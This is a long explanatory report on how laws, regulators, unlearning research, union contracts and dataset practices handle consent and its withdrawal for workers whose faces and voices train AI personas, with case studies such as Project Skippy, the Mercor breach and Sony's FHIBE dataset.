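Labeling laws are unusual in covering personas that don't resemble any real person. California's SB 1050, signed on September 16, 2026, requires video and audio advertisements to clearly disclose their use of AI-generated performers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs new law to protect workers*, 2026). New York has had a similar rule since June. California also strengthened its AI Transparency Act and banned the deletion of digital watermarks (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading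 AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. These laws protect audiences. Viewers can learn from a label that a performer is AI-generated, but not whose expressions were used to train it or whether those people agreed. Labeling also doesn't replace consent. Under the NO FAKES Act, a company could not defend an unauthorized replica on the grounds that it was labeled as AI.

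### The laws side by side

The table leaves out labeling laws, which don't depend on a worker's consent.

| Law | Trigger | What counts as consent | Limit on licenses | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Publishing a realistic intimate image | Voluntary authorization, free of coercion and misrepresentation | None | Nobody; prosecutors and the FTC enforce it |
| DEFIANCE Act (US bill) | Sexual deepfakes | Voluntary authorization, free of coercion | None | The person shown |
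| EU nudification ban | AI systems that make sexual images without consent | Consent of the person shown | None | Nobody under the ban; regulators enforce it |
| AB 2602 (California) and similar laws in New York and Illinois | A clause letting a replica replace in-person work | A reasonably specific clause, or suitable help from a lawyer or union | No time limit | The worker can contest the clause |
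| Section 3344 with SB 1111 (California, expected January 2027) | A replica in products or advertising | Prior consent in any form | None | The person copied |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | Making a voice or likeness public without authorization | Authorization in any form | None | The person copied and some record companies |
| NO FAKES Act (US bill) | Making a replica public without authorization | A signed, reasonably specific license | Ten years for adults | The person copied, some license holders and some record companies |
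| Danish proposal | Sharing a realistic imitation | Consent of the person imitated | No time limit | The person imitated |

### Training and output

None of these laws requires a company to get a worker's consent before training a model on their recordings. Most apply when someone publishes an image or releases a replica. AB 2602 applies to contracts, but only to terms about what a replica later performs. The EU ban and the provisions on tools in the ELVIS and NO FAKES Acts also cover software, but they apply based on what the software makes or is for, regardless of whose recordings trained it. The NO FAKES Act would shield the supplier of a general voice generator from liability for its customers' replicas, unless the supplier designed or promoted the generator for copying specific people without permission.

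California came close to regulating training. The California Legislature's *Contracts against public policy* (2024), the first version of AB 2602, also covered clauses that allowed the use of someone's "voice and likeness to train a generative artificial intelligence system", even if they didn't replace anyone's work. A company would have needed to detail all the proposed uses of the system unless a lawyer or union represented the worker. The bill would have applied to old contracts and required companies to tell workers by February 1, 2025, that the offending clauses were unenforceable.

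That version fits Project Skippy almost exactly. The tutors signed a broad release for training, apparently without representation, and could not have learned from the phrase "commercial products" what xAI would build. The June 10, 2024 version, which the Judiciary Committee examined that July, no longer included the training provision. Detailing every use of a general speech model might have been impossible, which was a practical reason to reword the provision, but legislators removed it entirely.

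Workers who object to the training itself have to rely on privacy law, such as BIPA or the GDPR, or on their contracts. Under the replica laws alone, an employer could train on the tutors' videos for years without risking a claim until it released a character that somebody recognized.

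## Withdrawing consent after a model is trained

In April 2025 several xAI tutors asked whether they could withdraw their consent, and the project leader didn't answer. A full answer would have been complicated because a recording may exist in several forms by the time a worker withdraws consent. The company has the original files and the measurements its software extracted from them, and it may have trained a model on both. Other companies may hold copies under a sublicense, and the public may already have downloaded the model's output.

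| What the worker wants removed | What the law can compel | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | Deletion on request in the EU and California, with exceptions | Delete them, though backups take longer |
| Extracted features | Usually the same, and Illinois sets a deadline for voiceprints and face scans | Delete them, if the company kept track of whose they are |
| Trained model | Deletion by order of a regulator, in rare cases | Retrain it, or partly suppress a voice |
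| Licensees' copies | The company must usually pass on the request in the EU and California | Nothing, once the files have left |
| Published output | Removal, if it breaks publicity, privacy or intimate-image law | Take it off the company's own service |

Stopping future use of a worker's recordings is usually much easier than undoing past use. A company can leave a tutor's video out of its next model at almost no cost, even if it can do little about a model already trained on it.

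### Revoking consent and ending a contract

A worker who "withdraws" may be either revoking consent, which takes back a permission, or ending a contract, which takes away the company's rights under it. Where the law allows workers to revoke consent, they can do it alone and without giving a reason. To end a contract, they normally need grounds, such as a serious breach or a clause that lets either side leave.

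Suppose Maya, an employee in Paris, has licensed her voice to a company for five years but changes her mind after one. If the company relies on her consent to use her voice, she can withdraw it under the GDPR, even though the license has four years left. If the company relies on the contract instead, she has no consent to withdraw. She could argue that the company doesn't need her voice to perform the contract, but she can't make it stop using her voice just by changing her mind.

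If Maya works in Ohio, she mostly has to rely on the contract. American courts are more willing to let people revoke permission they gave for free than permission they were paid for, and an employer would argue that her wage was payment. An irrevocable license would weaken her position further.

In 2015, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled against a man who wanted to withdraw his consent to appear in a former employer's promotional film. The court held that his consent didn't lapse when he left the company and that he needed a plausible reason to revoke it. The GDPR, which took effect three years later, doesn't require a reason for withdrawing consent.

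Neither step automatically gets anything deleted. Ending a license, for example, usually stops new uses but doesn't require the company to destroy its files. A worker who wants the recordings deleted should ask for that separately.

### Deletion requests in Europe and California

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand erasure if they have withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal basis for keeping the data. They can also do so if the company no longer needs the data or used it unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond, and it may refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data to defend a legal claim. It must also pass the request on to everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the worker asks, the company must say who those recipients are. A worker who signed a sublicensable release may have no other way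 to learn who has the recordings.

Whether the request applies to a trained model depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models don't store any. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious in an opinion that December, saying that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's personal data from it is insignificant. It cited a generator fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice as one example of a model that can't be anonymous. The request therefore applies to a direct clone, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a general speech model trained on half an hour of one tutor's speech and thousands of hours of other people's.

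The Board also said that regulators can order a company to erase data it used unlawfully and, if that isn't enough, the whole dataset or the model. But training on valid consent doesn't become unlawful when the worker later withdraws it. A worker who consented freely and then withdraws therefore has a weaker case for having the model erased than one whose consent was never valid. Many employees would have the stronger case, since European regulators seldom accept that an employee's consent is free.

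So far, regulators have been more willing to stop training than to undo it. In August 2024, Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the social network X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected that summer, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent. The announced terms did not cover any model already trained on the posts.

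California's privacy law also gives workers the right to have their data deleted, and the company has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it needs more time. It must tell its contractors, and any business it sold the data to, to delete their copies. But it may keep data for internal uses that the person would reasonably expect, and an employer whose form mentions training avatars would probably rely on that exception.

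Since January 2025, the California law has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. A model that can reproduce a tutor's voice on request fits that description fairly well, but a model that only reproduces a way of nodding learned from 200 people does not. No regulator or court is known to have used the new wording to make a company alter a model at a worker's request. Workers can't sue over a refused deletion, so they would have to complain to the state.

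### FTC orders to delete models

The clearest examples of companies having to destroy trained models come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. In one case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos, implied that it would not apply face recognition unless users turned it on, though it was on by default for most users. According to the FTC, the company also promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but kept them, and used some customers' photos to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses.

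Under a settlement that became final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete three things:

- the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts
- the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to them
- any face recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos

The third item was the most important, because deleting the photos alone would have let Everalbum keep what it had gained from them. The FTC had imposed a similar duty on Cambridge Analytica in 2019, over data taken from Facebook users, and has done so several times since. In 2023 it ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face images and the algorithms built with them, and to tell outside companies to do the same. That year Amazon paid $25 million to settle claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings after parents asked for their deletion. It also had to stop improving its products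 with voice data that people had asked it to delete.

The FTC issues these orders over broken promises, so a worker can't obtain one just by changing their mind. The most useful facts for the Project Skippy tutors would be the engineer's assurance about production and the form's promise about a "digital version". If xAI broke either, the FTC could call the practice deceptive. The agency mainly protects consumers, but in 2021 it recovered $61.7 million in tips that it said Amazon had withheld from delivery drivers.

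Workers can't bring such a case themselves, and the FTC takes up very few. Most of these companies settled and agreed to their orders, and Cambridge Analytica, which was bankrupt, never answered the complaint, so courts have hardly tested the limits of the agency's authority. A judge might well be reluctant to order a company to destroy a model trained on data from thousands of people because it misled one of them.

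### Three ways to make a model forget

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. Engineers attempt this in three main ways.

The most thorough way to honor a withdrawal is to delete the worker's data and train a new model from the beginning. The new model will have learned nothing from the worker's recordings, provided that the company also removes copies and any synthetic speech made from them. But retraining a large model could be costly, as *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) points out. If training took more than a week, a company that received a request every week and started over each time would never finish.

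Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead. In ordinary training, each step changes the parameters, θ, to reduce the error, L:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The crudest way to unlearn the withdrawn recordings is to change the minus sign to a plus for them, so that the model gets worse at reproducing them. It often gets worse at everything else too, because the same parameters that shape one person's voice also affect how the model pronounces words in every other voice.

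The third approach leaves the model's parameters unchanged and blocks a voice when someone tries to generate it. The company keeps a list of people who have opted out. Software checks each uploaded voice sample against that list and, if it finds a match, substitutes another voice or alters the calculation inside the model. This is quick, but the model still contains whatever it learned from the worker.

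### An experiment with ten voices

In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) were the first to try unlearning on a system that can clone a voice from a short sample. They trained their own copy of Voicebox, the Meta model at issue in the Illinois voiceprint suit, on about 50,000 hours of speech from some 7,000 people. They then tried to make the model unlearn the voices of ten of those people.

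Their best method uses the original model as a teacher. When the teacher receives a text without a voice sample, it reads the text in a random voice. The researchers gave a second copy of the model the same text with a sample from one of the ten people, and trained the copy to match the teacher's random voice. The copy gradually learned to ignore samples from those ten people. To preserve its ability to imitate everyone else, the researchers took most of the training examples from other speakers and trained the copy to imitate them faithfully, as usual.

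The table gives the similarity between each clone and the voice it was supposed to copy, and the percentage of words that speech recognition software got wrong. "Others" are people the model was still supposed to imitate.

| Method | Similarity, forgotten voices | Similarity, others | Word errors, forgotten voices | Word errors, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
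| Retrained without the ten people | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Reversed training steps | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Teacher method | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The teacher method's output scored 0.169 for similarity to the forgotten speaker. Two real recordings of the same person scored 0.66 on average, and recordings of different people scored 0.09, so the output was about as far from the forgotten speaker's voice as many strangers' voices are. Human listeners agreed, rating the original clones 4.44 out of 5 for similarity to the forgotten speakers and the new ones 1.28.

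Making the model forget speakers left its clones of other people's voices slightly less accurate and caused a few more word errors. The voices it produced without a sample were also somewhat less varied. Listeners noticed a moderate drop in the quality of speech generated from the forgotten speakers' samples, but almost none for other voices.

The second row poses the hardest problem for anyone drafting a right to withdraw. A worker who wanted their contribution completely removed would ask for the model to be retrained from scratch without it, but doing so barely changed the model's ability to copy the speakers. The model had learned to imitate voices in general, so it could still imitate these ten without having trained on their recordings. The teacher method stopped the imitation, but the experiment doesn't show that it removed everything the model had learned from the recordings. It even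 worked on a person who had never been in the training data.

A tutor who says "take my data out" and one who says "stop it sounding like me" want different things, and a company could honestly satisfy either request while ignoring the other. Granting either request would do little for a tutor who dislikes having helped make Ani, because that complaint isn't about a copied voice.

### What later experiments found

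The 2025 method has worked less well on other models. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, rebuilt it on F5-TTS, a newer speech generator. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity to the forgotten voices had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510. Similarity to other people's voices, which the method was meant to preserve, fell from 0.678 to 0.549.

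Their own method needs no further training and works while the model is speaking. They first average the model's internal activity for 30 other people. The difference between that average and its activity for someone who has opted out gives a direction, s, that roughly represents what is distinctive about that person's voice. The software then reduces the part of the activity, x, that lies along s:

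x_new = x − α(x·s)s

Setting α to 1 removes that part completely. Lee and colleagues used 1.2, which goes slightly past zero. Similarity fell to 0.477 for people in the training data and to 0.488 for people outside it. Other voices didn't change, because the software acts only on the voices of people who have opted out.

A score of 0.477 is still far from what a stranger's voice would score on the scale that Kim and colleagues published, though the two studies' scores may not be exactly comparable. The method also requires everyone who opts out to let the company keep their speaker embedding, which can be used to recognize them. In Illinois, the company might need a new written release to keep it.

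In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many people withdraw. They scored each method on how well it separated forgotten voices from the rest, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. For people in the training data, the best method that changed the model scored 0.95 with one person to forget, 0.77 with 15 and 0.64 with 100. For comparison, more than 200 tutors took part in Project Skippy.

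Suppressing a single voice also damaged the speech. Word errors on that person's samples rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, and a software rating of how natural the speech sounded fell from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. In the larger groups, speech that no longer resembled one forgotten person usually closely resembled another, partly because in a group of 100 people, somebody will sound like almost any voice. Even a filter that always identified the speaker correctly had this problem.

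That perfect filter separated the voices well at every group size, with scores of about 0.9. A realistic filter, which had to recognize people by comparing embeddings, scored 0.50 with one person to forget, no better than guessing. It also replaced the voices of many people who had never opted out. Recognizing the right person is the difficult part, and a stricter or looser threshold would only reduce one kind of mistake by increasing another.

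Lertpetchpun and colleagues found that voices from the training data were harder to suppress than voices the model had not been trained on. Data workers whose voices helped train a model are therefore harder to protect from it than strangers.

Someone with enough audio can also reverse the forgetting. When Kim and colleagues retrained their altered model on 15 minutes of speech from each forgotten person, similarity rose to 0.735, higher than before they altered the model. One minute per person wasn't enough. They regard this as a weak objection, because the retrained model had largely lost the ability to copy anyone else, and an attacker with that much audio could train some other model anyway. That is reasonable for an outside attacker, but an employer that has kept the original files already has plenty of audio. A 30-minute Project Skippy conversation would yield about 15 minutes of speech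 from each tutor if they talked equally.

Most methods of suppressing a voice in a trained model need recordings of it, so a company that took a worker's withdrawal of consent seriously would suppress the voice first and then delete the recordings. It would have to handle the same request again for its next model, which could clone the worker's voice from any sample a user uploaded. If the company has released the model for anyone to download, it can't change the downloaded copies, and whoever runs one can switch off a filter that blocks the voice.

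### Proving that a model used a recording

A worker who wants a model changed or destroyed may first have to show that it was trained on their recordings. They can use a signed release to prove that the company recorded them, but not to prove how it used the recording. Tutors at xAI still don't know which models were trained on their recordings.

A worker can ask the model to clone their voice, but a good clone is poor evidence that the model was trained on their recordings. In the ten-voice experiment, the model retrained without those people's recordings cloned their voices almost as well as the original did.

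Researchers use a more systematic test called membership inference, which checks for signs that a model treats its training data differently from new data. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (Ok, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a speech recognition model. The researchers trained the model on 100 people and chose five for it to forget. A second program then used the model's internal activity to estimate how likely it was that each person had been in the training data. The test used recordings that the model had not trained on, so it checked for traces of the speaker rather than of a particular sentence.

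The five people's average score was 60.1 before unlearning and 52.6 after it, almost the same as the 52.7 they received from a model that had never trained on them. This is good evidence that the unlearning worked on that measure, but it is weak evidence for a worker, because the gap between the two models was only about seven points even before unlearning.

An invented test shows how little such a gap would prove. Suppose it flags 60% of people whose recordings a company used and 53% of people whose recordings it didn't. If half of those tested were in the data, the chance that a flagged person was among them is

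60 ÷ (60 + 53) = 53%

The worker started with a 50% chance and has gained three points. A court would want a good deal more than that.

Membership inference can also wrongly identify someone whose voice was not used in training. In the early layers of the network, where the software mainly registers how a voice sounds, the test scored above 80% even on the model that had never trained on the five speakers. The scores differed meaningfully between the two models only in the middle layers. At the sixth layer, the test scored 75% on the model that had trained on the speakers and 52% on the one that hadn't. To interpret a score of 75%, an investigator needs to compare it with the score on a second model trained without the person, and usually only the company could provide that model.

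The test also requires access to the model's internal activity, which commercial services don't give their users. A worker would have to sue and persuade a judge to order the company to hand over the model. By then, the company's training records would be a cheaper way to settle the question. Europeans can ask for some of this information without suing, because the GDPR entitles them to know what data a company holds about them, why, and who has received it. California now requires developers to publish summaries of the data used to develop their generative AI, including whether it contains personal information. These summaries don't name contributors, and xAI sued in December 2025 to block the requirement.

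### Contributors who could only quit

Some people know that a company is using their data but have no way to withdraw it. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people, including annotators, content moderators, activists and AI researchers. Sabrina, a volunteer moderator whose platform supplies text to language models, said she could only leave a community she cared about or let companies use her data. Leaving wouldn't take back what she had already written.

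Fiona, a paid moderator, had signed a contract and seen samples of the work, but the job turned out to consist of gruesome videos from a war in her home country. Falen, who annotates therapy sessions for a mental health company, can refuse a session that is too distressing and receive another. Neither Sabrina nor Fiona could refuse part of their work without leaving the job.

The people in the study use pseudonyms, and none of them describes being recorded to train a synthetic face or voice. They mostly complain that they had nobody to ask, rather than that a formal request was refused. But their choice between staying on the company's terms and leaving was much the same as the one xAI's tutors faced under its "job requirement", and the license would still have covered a tutor who left.

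### The Mercor breach

Withdrawing consent does not stop people who have stolen a worker's recordings from using them. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for customers that have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models, and Mercor was among the thousands of companies affected. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that an extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The samples the gang posted reportedly included two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI.

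According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor, thieves reportedly took about three terabytes of video and identity documents, 211 gigabytes of candidate records, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. The candidate records reportedly include Social Security numbers. Nolan estimates that a terabyte holds roughly 1,000 hours of video, so the thieves may have up to 3,000 hours of people talking to a camera. Some of these people's passports or driving licenses may also be among the stolen files. This material is close to ideal for impersonation because a few seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, and the documents contain names to match.

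HR Dive found at least four lawsuits by Mercor's contractors in a California federal court in April. Contractors had filed at least seven proposed class actions by April 23, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The plaintiffs say that Mercor failed to protect their data. They also make claims closer to the question of consent, alleging that Mercor monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and used recorded job interviews to train AI models. If so, people supplied training data when they thought they were applying for work.

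Mercor said, "We strongly dispute the speculative claims in these lawsuits," and added that it complies with all relevant laws. Meta paused its work with the company while it investigated.

Many contractors may never argue their case in court. ClaimsHero, a law firm recruiting clients, says Mercor's agreement with its workers sends disputes to private arbitration, so the firm is preparing large numbers of individual claims. In June, Mercor asked a Texas federal judge to send a separate proposed class action, over workers' employment status, to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). No ruling on arbitration in the breach suits has been reported.

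In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent on June 25, Mercor told its workers that it had finished its investigation and that the breach had affected their personal information. It offered them free credit monitoring. This can alert someone to a loan taken out in their name, but it won't detect a cloned voice, and workers can't replace their faces.

A worker who asked Mercor in February to delete an interview might have prevented its theft. A request in April could still limit what Mercor did with the recording, but it couldn't affect the hackers' copy. Other copies may also exist, since workers acknowledged under an old version of Mercor's *Privacy Policy* that the company could send interview recordings to outside services, including language model providers. Routinely deleting interviews the company no longer needs would protect workers from this kind of harm better than a right to withdraw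 that they have to remember to use.

### Neon's exposed calls

Neon, the app that pays people to record their phone calls, had a similar failure in September 2025, within days of becoming popular. TechCrunch reporters found that any user could get other users' phone numbers, transcripts and links to the audio of their calls. The founder, Alex Kiam, took the app offline after the reporters alerted him. He told users that Neon was adding extra layers of security but didn't tell them that their recordings had been exposed, so they had no particular reason to ask for the recordings back.

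## Union agreements, revocable datasets and royalties

Deletion requests come too late for someone whose recordings have already leaked, and a company with a perpetual license has little reason to delete them before that happens. Better terms exist, mostly for actors. Unions negotiate consent and pay for whole groups of performers, a few research datasets let people withdraw, and some voice and avatar companies pay royalties or buy licenses that expire.

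### SAG-AFTRA's terms for digital replicas

SAG-AFTRA's video game contract covers voice acting, stunts and motion capture, in which sensors record a performer's movements for an animated character. This is probably the union work most similar to that of xAI's tutors. Members approved the contract in July 2025 with 95% in favor, ending a nearly year-long strike against companies including Activision, Electronic Arts and Disney, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members*.

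With limited exceptions, a game company needs a performer's separate written consent to a digital replica. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) explains that the consent must be clear, conspicuous and reasonably specific. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* reports that performers can suspend their consent during a strike, so a company can't use striking performers' voices to keep a game in production. Ordinary editing, such as removing noise or changing the pitch, doesn't count as making a replica.

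The contract protects performers' pay less when a company builds a replica without recording them, either from older material or by typing their name into an AI tool. The company must pay for the replica, but the two sides bargain freely over the amount. Famous actors may do well under this arrangement, but unknown ones have little bargaining power.

The two sides disagreed about older recordings. According to a comparison of their proposals that SAG-AFTRA (2025) published that March, the companies wanted the protections to cover only work done after the agreement, while the union wanted them to cover every new AI use, regardless of when the performer made the recording. Data workers have the same interest in this as actors, because a rule that covers only future recordings would not protect people a company has already filmed.

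The union's film and television contract runs from July 2026 to June 2030. Members ratified it with 91.4% in favor, Screen Daily reports. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its new AI terms, several of which deal with problems that the xAI release leaves open:

- A producer that uses a replica it did not create must pay at least the day rate for an actor, plus residuals, the further payments actors receive when a production is reused.
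- From July 2027, producers starting a new film or series need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica.
- A producer that transfers a replica to another company remains responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner accepts the same obligations in writing.
- Producers must limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need.
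- Producers may use recordings of auditions only for casting.

The rule on transfers would help a tutor whose employer had sublicensed their face, because the tutor could still hold the employer to its promises.

Other terms are weaker. Producers must have a business reason for asking to scan someone, but they don't have to volunteer what it is. A new limit on biometric data covers fingerprints, palmprints and iris scans but not faces and voices, the data a persona developer wants.

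The contract also requires a producer to notify the union and bargain before giving a human role to a realistic AI performer that isn't recognizable as any real person. Publicity law gives actors no such protection against a composite persona. The requirement protects actors who might have played the role, but it gives nothing to the people whose recordings trained the AI performer.

### Whether union contracts limit training

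According to SAG-AFTRA, its 2025 contract for commercials bars advertisers from using performers' data to train AI without consent, and requires them to pay one and a half times the normal session fee for a performance by a replica, plus the usual payments for showing the commercial.

The film and television contract gives actors much less protection. If a producer sells a license to train AI on its actors' performances, it must notify the union and, if asked, meet to discuss the license, including any payment. The producer doesn't need the actors' consent and doesn't have to pay them. Even the duty to notify applies only if the buyer is an unaffiliated company, the producer receives compensation, and the license is for training a generative AI system commercially available to the public. A studio that trained its own private model on the same films would not have to notify the union under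 this clause. RedShark News reports that the Writers Guild of America accepted a similar arrangement in April 2026, with notice but no required payment.

Even a powerful union has found it easier to win control over replicas than over training. An actor can say that a replica took a day's work from them, but that claim is much harder to make about a model that learned a little from each of ten thousand performances.

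There is little public evidence yet on how well the union can enforce these terms. The video game performers were on strike for most of a year to win them. Along with the AI protections, they got an immediate pay rise of 15.17% and three later rises of 3% each, about 26% in all.

### Equity's vote on refusing scans

In December 2025 Equity, the British actors' union, asked its film and television members if they would refuse digital scans at work to win adequate protection from AI. Wiggin's *AI in Film and TV* reports that 99.6% of those who voted said yes. Turnout was 75% of the 7,746 eligible members, or about 5,800 people, according to Screen Daily.

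The vote was only indicative, so Equity would have needed a formal ballot before calling industrial action. It is also easier to say yes in a survey than to refuse a scan on set. Pact, which represents producers, replied that most productions don't scan their cast, according to Particle.news' *UK Actors Vote Overwhelmingly to Refuse On-Set Digital Scans*. If that is right, producers could have promised not to misuse scans without giving up much.

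Each actor still learned from the vote how many colleagues felt the same way, which xAI's tutors could not know when they signed. A production can easily replace one extra who won't be scanned, but not the whole cast.

### Why most data workers have no union contract

American employees have a legal right to form a union, so xAI's full-time tutors could have tried to form one. But a first contract often takes more than a year to negotiate, and the tutors' jobs were expected to last about six months. Independent contractors don't have this right under federal labor law, and they may break antitrust law if they agree on a minimum price.

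App contributors often don't know whom they would be bargaining with. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes a project that asked people in several countries for photos and short videos of their identity documents. Americans received $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. The advertisement did not say where the documents would go. Workers on such projects often sign confidentiality agreements. Appen, one of the largest platforms, forbids its workers to discuss confidential information in outside chat groups.

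Customers can also switch suppliers. Dias cites an investigation by SOMO, a Dutch research organization, which found that five large technology companies used at least 30 data work suppliers, 18 of them working for Amazon. Google ended its contract with Appen after American workers demanded a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. Other workers might understandably conclude that the demand was the reason, though the timing doesn't prove it.

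Data workers still organize, and Dias found her sources in online groups where workers help one another with tasks. In Nairobi in 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated or labeled content for technology companies voted to form a union, and Kenyan workers have since founded the Data Labelers Association. Neither group is known to have won a contract covering faces or voices. The best evidence that collective pressure can work without a union comes from Meta, which let employees pause its tracking software after about a month of protests. Those employees were well paid and knew which company they worked for, advantages that most app contributors lack.

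### FHIBE, a dataset people can leave

FHIBE is a collection of photographs for testing whether computer vision works equally well for different people. Sony AI released it in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas.

Sony recruited the people in the photographs through outside data companies. According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the invitation had to state the purpose, the pay range, that the photographs and personal details would be public, and the risk that strangers might use them for deepfakes or to pose as someone else online. The data companies could not pay people to recruit their friends, because such payments might have put the friends under pressure. The companies had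 to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to the people in the photographs was 12 times that.

Anyone in the dataset can withdraw at any time, for any reason, and keep the money. The process has several steps:

1. The person writes to Sony by email or through the website, asking it to delete some or all of their data.
2. Sony confirms who they are and, within 30 days, removes their images and the labels attached to them.
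3. Sony publishes a new version, if possible with a replacement image of someone similar in age, pronouns and ancestry.
4. Sony emails everyone who downloaded the old version and tells them to delete it, as their license requires.

The last step is possible because users must register before downloading. Sony also promises not to keep any individual's data for more than 20 years.

Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), updated in October, ended all earlier FHIBE licenses and ordered users to delete their copies. Sony did this because it had moved the dataset to a platform called Mozilla Data Collective, not because anyone had withdrawn. It is not known how many users complied, or how many people have withdrawn from the dataset. Sony can use the license against a researcher who ignores the order, if it finds out.

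FHIBE excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions, and of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Sony's datasheet gives no reason for excluding the four states, but all of them have laws on biometric or personal data that raise a company's legal risk. These strong legal protections may have kept their residents from taking part, as with xAI's refusal to hire tutors in Illinois. Participants also had to pass a short English test because all the forms were in English.

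### Whether the method could work for training

FHIBE was expensive for its size. Collecting 28,703 images cost about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and checking, legal services and the data platform cost another $450,000. Sony published only 10,318 of the images, so the total comes to

($308,500 + $450,000) ÷ 10,318 = $73.51 per published image

That doesn't include the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Problems with consent or copyright forms alone ruled out 5,855 images, a fifth of those collected. Good pay also attracted fraud, with some people apparently submitting photographs of others. Xiang and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to collect data this way on the scale training requires.

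A persona developer may find it easier to build a dataset with consent. A company that films its own staff knows who is in the picture, and legal and software costs don't double when the number of people does. Meta recorded more than twice as many people for its virtual characters as FHIBE contains. PilotTTS was trained on 200,000 hours of speech. Paying speakers for that much at the reported price of $0.50 a minute would cost $6 million, which the largest AI companies could afford but a small company couldn't.

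Withdrawal is harder to scale. Sony lets users train models on its FHIBE dataset only to develop methods for detecting or reducing bias, so it can usually remove a photograph without anyone having to change a model. But participants had to accept that withdrawing would not affect technology others had already derived from their data.

*HABIT* (2026), a video dataset made to train robots, shows how a right to withdraw from training data can work. Its creators promise to remove a person's recordings from the sites they control within 14 business days and to exclude them from their own future training. They don't promise to retrain finished models, and the consent form makes clear that they can't recall copies other people have downloaded. The dataset has only about ten participants, so it is little evidence of how withdrawal works at scale, but excluding someone from the next model isn't much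 harder with 10,000 participants if the company has kept track of whose recordings are whose.

### Royalties and licenses that expire

Some companies pay performers according to how much customers use their likeness. ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic speech, lets people share a clone of their own voice in its public library and pays them when customers generate speech with it. The owner can remove the voice, but may first have to wait for a notice period promised to customers to end. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI presenters for business videos, has hired actors under time-limited licenses. In March 2025 it announced a pool of shares worth $1 million for the actors behind its most popular avatars.

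Royalties give performers a reason to want their clone to succeed, as do company shares, less directly. Both arrangements mostly reward people whose voice or face customers choose by name. They leave out anyone who contributed to a composite or a general speech model, where nobody can sensibly measure one person's contribution. Performers also have to trust the company's figures unless the contract lets them inspect the records.

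A flat fee can leave a voice actor badly underpaid when the voice succeeds. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025), in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, interviewed the original male voice actor for a large technology company's assistant. He had received a fee for one session and a yearly payment for not working for competitors. His contract covered any technology "now known or unknown, in perpetuity", and he had not asked a lawyer to read it. He later learned from his daughter and a friend that other companies were renting his voice. It appeared in commercials, explainer videos and a video game, and he received no further pay. He has since negotiated a higher rate, but the assistant's female voice actor reportedly earns about $250,000 a year, far more than he does.

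### What voice actors fear besides losing pay

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 20 professional voice actors with between four and 20 years of experience. To the familiar demands for consent, credit and compensation, the study adds three more concerns, and it calls the combined list of six PRAC3:

- Privacy: a voice can identify its owner, so a clone could fool a bank or a relative.
- Reputation: a clone can say things that the actor finds shameful. One actor had voiced an ordinary anime character whom someone later put into AI-generated pornography.
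- Accountability: so many agents, studios and platforms handle a recording that the actor often can't find out who misused it.

More money would not resolve any of these. An actor who received a generous royalty on the pornographic version would probably still want it taken down.

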